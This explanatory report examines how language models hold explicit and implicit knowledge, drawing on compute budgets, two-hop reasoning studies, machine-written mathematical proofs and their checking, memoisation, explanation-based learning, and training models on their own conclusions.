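Someone has to supply the correct solution in advance, and a high score does not show that the hint explains anything. A hint that just contained the words "37 and 43" would score very well. Hongler and Emil noticed a related weakness in a game where the player must find a short prefix that makes a given text probable. The player can win just by repeating some of the text's rarest words.

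### Perfect chess and the compute budget

Hongler and Emil's 2025 definition had no limit on computation, so they accepted that a model that can recognise legal chess moves implicitly knows perfect play. A program could ask the model which moves are legal, follow every possible game to its end, and work backwards to the best move. In a similar example of theirs, the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A model that can check a colouring would implicitly know how to find one, even though a network of 100 points has about 5 × 10^47 possible colourings. They concede that the range of implicit questions is absurdly large. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, limited to questions that an algorithm can settle.

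The budget in the 2026 version excludes perfect play, since following every continuation to the end of the game would exceed any realistic limit. But Hongler and colleagues don't say how large the budget is, so their definition doesn't settle less extreme cases. They also don't say whether explicit and implicit knowledge have the same budget. If a model could use a thousand passes to write a reply, but a program reading its probabilities could use only one, some of the model's explicit knowledge would no longer be part of its implicit knowledge.

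Ordinary competent chess is a harder case than perfect play. Hongler and colleagues suggest that a program could score a position by comparing a model's log-likelihoods for "white is winning" and "black is winning". If the model were good enough, a program that looked a few moves ahead using this score might play reasonably well with modest computation. As with the Go program, we can say that the model and the search together know the move, though the model alone may not.

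A budget also fails to exclude programs that can answer without the model. A chess engine that never uses the model is an algorithm too, and so is a program that looks up the capital of Norway in its own table. If the definition is taken literally, every model would implicitly know whatever such programs can answer within the budget, even a network with random weights. Hongler and Emil clearly don't intend this, since they describe implicit knowledge as information contained in the model's probabilities. An experimenter can check where the knowledge came from by running the same program with an untrained network in place of the model, since answers that are just as good after the swap came from the program.

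Knowledge that a model reaches through chain of thought can count as either explicit or implicit. Hongler and Emil note that a reasoning model eventually writes an answer, which makes the result explicit, but that one can also regard the reasoning as an algorithm that extracts implicit knowledge from the model. Stating the budget removes most of the ambiguity. If a model needs 2,000 tokens of working to multiply two six-digit numbers, it knows the product explicitly only when the budget covers that working.

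### Questions that a model cannot answer about itself

Better training might teach a model to report many of its own probabilities, but the model provably cannot answer some questions about itself. Hongler and Emil demonstrate this with a two-player game. White writes a 1,000-token text, then Black writes a 50-token one. A program puts Black's text in front of White's and computes how unlikely White's text is according to a model. White gains that many points and Black loses as many, so White wants a text that no 50-token introduction can make predictable.

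There are only finitely many texts of 1,000 tokens, so a best one exists, and a program with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. Under the 2025 definition, the model therefore knows it implicitly. Suppose the same model plays White and, when it reads the rules, writes this best text with a probability of at least one half. The rules take fewer than 50 tokens to describe, so Black can write them out. White's text then has a probability of at least one half after Black's, so the surprise is at most 0.7.

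The best text must score far higher than that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts for White and only 10^250 for Black. Each of Black's texts can make only a few of White's probable, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Most of White's texts are therefore extremely improbable whatever Black writes, and for at least one of them the surprise is always above 10,000. So the model's text was not the best one, which contradicts the assumption. Hongler and Emil compare the argument to the paradox of "the shortest sentence that cannot be described in ten words", which is itself a ten-word description.

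The proof applies only if White's text comes directly after the rules. If the model first wrote a long chain of thought, the text might still be improbable directly after the rules, without contradiction. A compute budget also weakens the example. No program could search 10^5000 texts, so the model would not implicitly know the best one either.

A simpler invented question works even with very little computation. Someone asks a model to begin its reply with the token it is least likely to begin with. A program can find this token in one pass by looking for the lowest probability. The model cannot give it reliably, because in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the least probable one has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. If training made the model more likely to write that token, a different token would become the least probable. Another model could answer correctly, since its replies don't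 affect the first model's probabilities.

Most of a model's failures to describe itself can't be proved unavoidable in this way. In another example from Hongler and Emil, a prompt repeats the word "Elephant" five times, then asks the model to ignore everything before the question and say how it would answer if asked to name five random animals. The repeated word still affects the answer, so the model doesn't give the answer it would have given without the repetition. A program can find that answer by giving the model only the request for five random animals.

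### Explicit knowledge as a record that others can use

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, use the same two words for a different distinction. They call knowledge explicit if it is recorded outside the system that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it, and implicit if it exists only in a model's weights or activations. They are interested in what one AI system can pass on to another, because developers often replace these systems within months and cannot easily move what an old model has learned into a new one.

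Gao and colleagues propose that each unit of explicit knowledge should record its content, how it is stored, when it holds, where it came from, and its status, such as whether someone observed it or only inferred it. For example, a log of an AI system's actions on a shopping site is only a record of experience. A rule drawn from that log, such as checking the order history before retrying a payment that has timed out, becomes explicit knowledge if it is recorded with its conditions and supporting evidence. They do not count extra weights that developers generate from documents as explicit knowledge, because people cannot read or correct the weights directly.

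The two usages conflict even in simple cases. If a model reliably answers that ants have six legs, Hongler and colleagues count that knowledge as explicit, while Gao and colleagues count it as implicit as long as it exists only in the weights. If a researcher publishes the log-likelihood that a model gives to a sentence, with the model's version and the method, that figure becomes explicit in Gao and colleagues' sense, but the model is no more able to state it than before. A database that a model never consults can likewise hold a lot of explicit knowledge without adding to what the model knows.

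The external-record definition is useful for deciding what other people can check, correct or pass on. It is much less useful for describing what a particular model knows, because it counts everything in the weights as implicit. That includes both facts the model states whenever asked and facts it holds but never states, even though experimenters can measure the difference.

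## Making a consequence explicit by proving it

Someone who can multiply has everything she needs to find the factors of 8,051, but she probably can't name them. The factors are implied content until she derives them, which takes four steps.

1. She states the question: which two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 8,051?
2. She searches for a derivation. She could divide by each prime in turn, but the first one that goes in exactly is 83, the 23rd prime. Or she could look for two squares that differ by 8,051, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The first square above 8,051 is 90², or 8,100. It is too large by 49, which is 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.
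3. She checks the result. One multiplication is enough: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.
4. She records the conclusion with its grounds, so that anyone who doubts it can repeat the check. If she also memorises it, she won't have to search again.

Using squares worked on the first attempt because the two factors are close together. With 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, she would have to try 1,254 squares, while division would succeed at the second prime. She can't tell beforehand which method will be quicker. Whichever method she uses, even guessing, she can check the answer with a single multiplication.

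### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it, because the searcher has to choose among many paths. Suppose ten moves are legal at every point in a derivation and the shortest proof takes 20 moves. Checking that proof means examining 20 moves, but a blind search may have to go through as many as 10^20 sequences. Mathematicians do much better than this because they have learned from experience which moves are promising, though the right move may not look promising.

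A real example involves strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The problem is to collect as many strings as possible without including three different ones whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the philosophers Duede and Davey describe how researchers had a language model write and improve programs that build such collections. One program produced a collection of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Checking this collection means going through its 130,816 pairs of strings, because only one other string could complete a forbidden trio with each pair. The number of ways to choose 512 strings from the 6,561 possible ones has more than 700 digits.

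In 2026 a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which systems of polynomials have inverses. The conjecture had been open for almost 90 years. The counterexample fits in a tweet, and a reader can check it by computing a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who called the counterexample "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

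Some answers have no obvious short check. If someone claims that 8,053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply, and the simplest check is to repeat the divisions by all 24 primes up to 89.

Nobody has proved that finding solutions must be harder in general than checking them. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. The usual guess is no. Many computer scientists assumed a stronger statement, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve one such problem grows exponentially in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the hypothesis, and it released the output for experts to study, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If the disproof is correct, solutions to that problem can be found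 faster than people thought, but perhaps still not efficiently.

A program could eventually find a proof of any provable theorem by submitting every possible text to a system that only recognises proofs. A realistic compute budget rules out this search, just as it rules out perfect chess. Within such a budget, the system knows how to tell a proof from a non-proof, but it comes to know most theorems only when someone gives it a proof.

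Recognition also helps a system reject its own failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* recounts a story from Noam Brown of OpenAI about a Stanford professor who asked him to try the same unsolved problem on each new model. In 2025 the model still couldn't solve it, but for the first time it recognised that it couldn't. This is one anecdote, so it is only weak evidence of a trend.

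### What the questioner supplies

Plato's *Meno* contains an early dispute about whether questioning draws out knowledge or supplies it. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which would give an area of 16 square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. When he admits he doesn't know, Socrates adds three more squares of the same size to make one large square and draws a diagonal across each of the four. The diagonals enclose a tilted square made of four half-squares, each with an area of two square feet. The boy works out that its area is eight, so the side he is looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

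Plato used the scene to argue that acquiring knowledge means recalling forms that our souls encountered before birth, as Avigad (2026) recounts in *Mathematical Understanding*. The obvious objection is that Socrates drew the diagonals, and that many of his questions required only a "yes". In Plato's favour, the boy could count and compare for himself, and he gave up his wrong answers once he had worked out the areas. But he only checked the construction that Socrates had found. Even Socrates says that the boy has only true opinions so far, and that he will need to answer the same questions many times and in many forms before he has knowledge.

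An experimenter can turn this dispute into a test by checking what information each prompt adds. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" adds none. The hint "The smaller one is between 80 and 90" cuts the candidates for the smaller factor from 24 primes to two, 83 and 89. The question "Are they 83 and 97?" contains the whole answer. Someone who succeeds only with the last prompt has shown that she can check the factors by multiplying them, but not that she can find them.

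If a person or model without the relevant knowledge does just as well with the same prompts, the answer was in the prompts. The experimenter can also mix in questions that lead towards a wrong answer and see whether the respondent follows them. Solving a new problem without help shows that the respondent now has the method, but not that they had it before the questioning. If the boy could double a square with five-foot sides the next day, he might have learned how from Socrates.

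### Two facts that a model fails to combine

Researchers can run a cleaner version of this experiment with language models, because they can choose which facts to teach. A *two-hop* question requires two facts, one of which leads to the other. For example, naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. A model that answers correctly may have combined the two facts, or it may have seen the answer itself in its training text.

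Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented facts so that no model could already have learned the answers. They made up 693 trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on both facts from every trio, in separate examples and with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 trios, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", using answers both with and without written steps. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 trios for the test.

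The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also compute log-likelihoods, but these didn't reveal the conclusion either, because the correct city scored about the same as a city from another question.

The instruction to answer step by step contains no facts about Russ or Hay, so the prompt didn't supply the answer. The model's own first step helped by putting the name "Hay" into the text. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when the model doesn't write out this step, it may represent "Hay" internally in a form that works for producing the name but not for looking up facts about her.

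They also tested whether the network stores the facts in the wrong order. It processes its layers one after another, so it can use the second fact only if that fact is stored in a later layer than the first. Random placement would get the order right about half the time, so the wrong order could not fully explain scores at chance. Accuracy did not improve when they trained the first facts into Llama's earlier layers and the second into later ones, or when they added a training signal that encouraged the network to represent the spouse's name internally.

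Llama did answer some two-hop questions correctly without written steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them among ten unrelated trios. This fits Stalnaker's suggestion that part of deduction is bringing together information from separate compartments. But the same-document result may not involve deduction, since the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

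An experiment that mixed invented and real facts provides better evidence of silent reasoning. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without written steps. No training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts. But it would have scored about 65 per cent if it had combined every pair it could recall. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made so much difference.

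These models are old by 2026 standards, and the gap between answers with and without written steps may shrink as models grow. Research from 2025 cited by Balesni and colleagues found some real two-hop reasoning in larger models, alongside other routes to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a pathway through the intermediate fact, as well as shortcuts that skip it. Yang and colleagues concluded that memorised answers explain much but not all of models' success on real-world questions.

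The fine-tuned models therefore explicitly knew both facts about Russ and Hay, but they explicitly knew the conclusion only if the budget included a written step.

### Proofs that machines write

For long proofs, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which both the theorem and its proof are code. A program checks that each step follows by an accepted rule from the axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

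AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, used a language model to guide its search for proofs in Lean. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. In 2025 a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* attributes the improvement to dropping the requirement that every step be formally verifiable. Someone has to check the newer system's proofs afterwards, whereas Lean had already checked AlphaProof's.

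Even a correct proof may not be a new derivation. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had retrieved existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful but was not a new derivation.

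In 2026, developers published both checked and unchecked proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that the start-up Axiom had placed proofs in such journals, pairing readable text with Lean code.

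On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

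A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*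 (2026).

A chatbot's opinion can't replace such a check. The mathematician Melissa Lee recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that when she asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Neither that reply nor a favourable one would establish whether the result is right.

A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code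 did not match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so outsiders cannot yet read it.

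Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how much the model contributed to it. OpenAI said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The answer may be correct while people still disagree about who supplied it, as with Meno's slave.

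### Knowing a theorem without understanding its proof

If one machine writes a proof and another checks it, perhaps nobody understands it. Philosophers began to argue about who knows a theorem whose proof relies on a machine after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to check.

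Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that our knowledge of this theorem is empirical because it relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reason cannot establish that premise, just as it cannot establish that a thermometer works. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the knowledge was empirical, but held that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense, so using a computer had changed nothing fundamental.

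Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma uses it without adding "my memory is reliable" to her premises, although she would withdraw the lemma if she discovered that she had misremembered. Burge held that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it was carrying out their own method and they could in principle say what it was doing at every moment. He concluded that their knowledge was *a priori*, meaning that its justification did not depend on observation.

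Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument but deny that it extends to neural networks. Suppose a network that has never misclassified a map classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. Nobody knows what method it used, so its record gives good inductive grounds for believing the theorem but no mathematical knowledge of it. They would say the same of a genius whose explanations nobody could follow. But if the network also produces a proof, a program can check it one inference at a time, as a person would. Whoever runs this program knows a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for any human to read.

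This answer works only if she knows which statement the program checked. Someone who saw that Lean had accepted a Navier–Stokes proof and assumed it was the one in the paper would have been wrong about the proof, though probably right about the theorem. A defender of Tymoczko could add that she also relies on the hardware, and Burge would reply that she needs no evidence that it is reliable unless she has a reason to doubt it. They disagree about the kind of justification she has, but on either view she can state the theorem and say why she accepts it, so she knows it explicitly.

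She may still not understand why it is true. Avigad illustrates the difference with an observation by the Greek mathematician Diophantus. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². School algebra proves the general case:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides, but that doesn't explain why such a formula should exist. A second proof uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. We define the *norm* of a + bi as a² + b² and show that the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Since (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, the formula follows. Unlike the first proof, this one explains where the two squares on the right come from.

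William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. Some of the October manuscripts have met with the same complaint. A colleague of Lee's found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called publication a first step towards human understanding of the results and said that their involvement did not validate them.

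## Keeping a proved result by memorising it

Someone who has found that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can memorise the factors and give them immediately, without the computation needed to search for them again. But she may forget how she got them, and a result that she can only recite is hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong. The loss is small here, because a single multiplication shows that the factors are right, but it could be large for a result with a long proof. Computer scientists have dealt with this trade-off since the 1950s, in programs that store answers, programs that store rules, and now neural networks, where it is much harder to tell what a stored result can be used for.

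### Tables of answers

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that improved with practice. In one method, which he called rote learning, the program saved positions with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that programmers would now call this memoisation. If a saved score came from looking three moves ahead, and a later search reached that position after three moves, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead while searching only three.

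The modern name comes from Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Michie (1968), in *“Memo” Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed giving every function in a program a "rule part" that calculates values and a "rote part" that stores them in a table. The program adds each result the rule part calculates to the table. The machine itself selects whether to calculate, look up or do some of each. Popplestone (1998), in a summary also called *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, reproduces Michie's example of factorials, with a table limited to 100 entries. If the table already contains 10! = 3,628,800, the program can find 12! with two multiplications, as 12 × 11 × 3,628,800 = 479,001,600.

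Storing results saves far more work when a procedure repeats its own calculations. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, and a program that follows this definition literally makes 2,692,537 calls to find the thirtieth, because it keeps recalculating the small ones. If it stores each result in a table, it calculates only 31 values, once each.

A table entry contains a question and an answer but no reasons. If a programmer corrects a mistake in the rule, the entries that the old rule produced stay wrong until someone clears the table. The online essay *Truly Part Of You* suggests testing stored knowledge by asking whether you could regenerate it if someone deleted it from your mind. A program that stores only the fact that seven plus six is thirteen fails the test. A memo function passes because it also keeps the rule. One reader of the essay replied that he memorises as little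 as possible and derives the rest, so the few things he does store are the ones he couldn't recover. Failing the test may therefore be a sign that someone memorises only what they can't derive, and the test is most informative about results that someone claims to have derived.

### Storing a rule from one proof

A table entry answers only one question. In the 1980s several groups wrote programs that derived a general rule from a single worked example by proving that the example fitted a concept and keeping the general part of the proof. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a common method for doing this. The program needs a definition of the concept, an example of it, rules and facts about the subject (the *domain theory*), and an *operationality criterion*, which limits the terms the finished rule may use, normally to properties that are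 easy to check.

In the main example, the concept is "safe to stack". By definition, x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y. The program receives a description of a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, standing on a blue end table. The description doesn't give either object's weight.

1. From the rule that weight is volume times density, it derives that the box weighs 0.1.
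2. From the rule that end tables weigh 5 unless there is information to the contrary, it derives that the table weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack the box on the table. This completes the proof.
4. It works back through the proof from the conclusion, replacing the particular objects and numbers with variables and collecting the conditions that each step needs.
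5. It stores the result: if x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d is less than 5, then it is safe to stack x on y.

The stored rule leaves out the colours because the proof never used them. A program that learned by comparing examples might need many differently coloured boxes to discover that colour is irrelevant. The program that stored the rule can apply it to another box and end table with one multiplication and one comparison. For a box with a volume of 20 and a density of 0.2, the product is 4, so the box is safe to stack. The rule covers only the part of the definition that the proof used. If the product were 6, the rule would not apply, but stacking might still be safe, since the table might not be fragile.

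The stored rule also omits some of the facts that justify it. The 5 in the rule is a default weight for end tables, but a reader cannot tell that from the rule alone. If someone later corrects the default to 3, the stored rule will still contain 5 and will allow boxes that are too heavy.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, gave a reason for keeping the old proof. An earlier program by Patrick Winston and colleagues defined a cup as a stable, open vessel that someone can lift. It borrowed its proof that a cup is liftable from suitcases, which are liftable because they have handles. A small pail with a suitcase handle across the top therefore counts as a cup, although the drinker's hand gets in the way. Adding "someone can drink from it" to the definition doesn't help, because the pail may satisfy each requirement separately. Checking every interaction between the requirements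 would be far too slow. DeJong and Mooney proposed letting the program store the faulty rule and use it until it failed. The program could then go back through the stored proof and find that the handle position that made the pail liftable also obstructed drinking. They knew of no existing system that did this.

Mitchell and colleagues supplied the operationality criterion as a fixed input. DeJong and Mooney also had doubts about this, because which properties are easy to check depends on what the program can already do. They wanted the program to work out the criterion as it went along.

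### Whether the program has learned anything

The rule about end tables follows from the domain theory, which the program had from the start. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich asked whether such a program had learned anything it did not already know. He used Allen Newell's method of describing a system by its goals and knowledge, which counts everything implied by that knowledge as already known. Under this description, the stacking program has the same knowledge before and after the example. Dietterich used the term *symbol-level learning* for improvement that adds nothing to what a system knows.

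Newell's description assumes logical omniscience, so Dietterich's conclusion depends on unlimited compute. If the program could apply only one rule, it could classify a new box only after the example. Mitchell and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that without their operationality criterion there would be "nothing to learn", since the original definition would already be a correct answer. Michie's definition of learning in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) covers this case, because it counts a program as learning if its information becomes more accurate, larger in amount, or "cheaper or faster to deliver".

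In this report's terms, the rule was implied content, and storing it makes it available within a smaller budget. The example may also have added information that the domain theory did not contain. The theory implies countless rules, and encountering a box on an end table is some evidence that this one will be useful.

### When storing pays

A stored rule costs time even when it turns out not to apply, because the program has to check whether it does. Steven Minton measured this cost in a planning program called PRODIGY, which used explanation-based learning to acquire rules about which steps to try. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), he defined a rule's utility as:

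utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner takes 10 seconds to solve an average problem. One rule saves 2 seconds whenever it applies, applies to one problem in 50, and takes 0.01 seconds to check. Its utility is 2 × 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.03 seconds per problem, so it is worth keeping. Another rule saves as much time when it applies and takes as long to check, but applies to only one problem in 1,000. Its utility is 2 × 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.008 seconds per problem. A planner with 1,000 rules like the second, all of them correct, would save 2 seconds on an average problem but spend 10 seconds checking the rules, so it would take 18 seconds instead of 10.

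Minton found that, in practice, a program can spend more time testing its stored rules than the rules save in search. He had PRODIGY estimate the utility of each rule and discard those with a negative value. Plain tables have less of this problem, because searching a well-designed table takes about as long with a million entries as with a hundred. But they use up memory, which is why Michie's factorial table had a limit and Samuel's program discarded positions that it rarely met.

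Gilbert Harman gave people similar advice in *Change in View* (1986). His principle of clutter avoidance is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. Someone who believes that it is raining could validly infer that it is raining or Paris is in Norway, that it is raining or Paris is in Chad, and so on without end, but none of these conclusions is worth the time to infer or the memory to keep. Harman used the principle to argue that rational people need not believe everything their beliefs imply.

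He applied the same reasoning to grounds. Keeping track of why one believes each thing is itself clutter, so people mostly don't, and Harman thought it reasonable to keep a belief until one has a positive reason to think its grounds were bad. Burge's mathematician does this when she relies on a lemma she remembers proving. Harman's example of Karen illustrates the risk. Karen is a student who did well in a history course, but her aptitude test scores indicate no talent for history, so she concludes that the course must have been easy. Then she learns that the scores were someone else's. If she has forgotten that her opinion of the course rested on them, she will keep the opinion.

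### Training a network on its own conclusions

Developers can also store a language model's conclusions by having the model write them out and then training it on what it wrote. Adding rules to a planner can slow it down, but this training doesn't lengthen a pass through the network, because the new information goes into weights that the model uses anyway. The drawbacks are the extra training and any damage to what the model had already learned.

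*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It starts from seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or the model itself.

1. The model writes statements that follow from each seed, and others that contradict it.
2. For each statement, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false".
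3. The program considers the possible ways of labelling the seed and its relatives true or false. It throws out the inconsistent ones, in which the seed is true but an implication is false or a contradiction is true. It keeps the most probable of the rest, multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan", and the model gives it a probability of 0.7 of being true. It gives the contradictory statement "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" a probability of 0.6 (both numbers are invented). Judged separately, both statements would be labelled true. The program rejects that combination, and the highest-scoring one left labels the seed true and the other statement false, with a score of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

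Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Without outside information, it raised the model's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model labelled both claims true fell from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from deduction, because fine-tuning only on seeds that the model already rated as probable gave 80.0 per cent accuracy, and the difference between that and 83.5 is within the variation between runs.

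A model that trains on its own output can entrench its errors. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the method makes a correct answer more probable under certain conditions. If the seeds are right at least 80 per cent of the time, a correct seed has to make the right answer at least 1.25 times as probable on average. If they are right only 30 per cent of the time, it has to make it more than three times as probable. The proof therefore gives the method least support on subjects where the model is usually wrong.

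The deductions contributed more when the researchers taught the model something new. A model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten such changes gave 0.7 per cent accuracy on questions about their consequences. Accuracy reached 41.7 per cent when the model first combined each change with related facts it already had, then trained on the resulting deductions. With 1,000 changes at once, the best version of the method reached only 15.4 per cent, against 4.1 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

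Other researchers train models to give the answer without the reasoning that led to it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained models to write out their working, then removed the working a little at a time from the beginning while training continued. GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy and no written steps. Standard training failed beyond four digits. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model cannot have stored the products. It had learned to calculate them in far fewer passes than writing out the working would take.

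Go programs do the same with search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated continuations before each move in its practice games. Its developers then trained the network to predict how often the search had tried each move and who went on to win. The improved network guided the next search. In 1968, Michie had similarly suggested that the rule part of a function might modify itself to agree better with the table. Without search, the network became almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The full program was still much stronger than its network, so a single pass through the network did not capture a large part of what the search found.

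### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually answer the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. The researchers invented celebrities, wrote 30 versions of each fact, and fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on them. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and always after it for others.

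| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model might have drawn the reverse conclusion without stating it, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name after the description. It was no more probable than a random name from the training set. More paraphrases, bigger models and a larger set of facts made no difference, and neither did including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. But a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can easily answer the reverse question.

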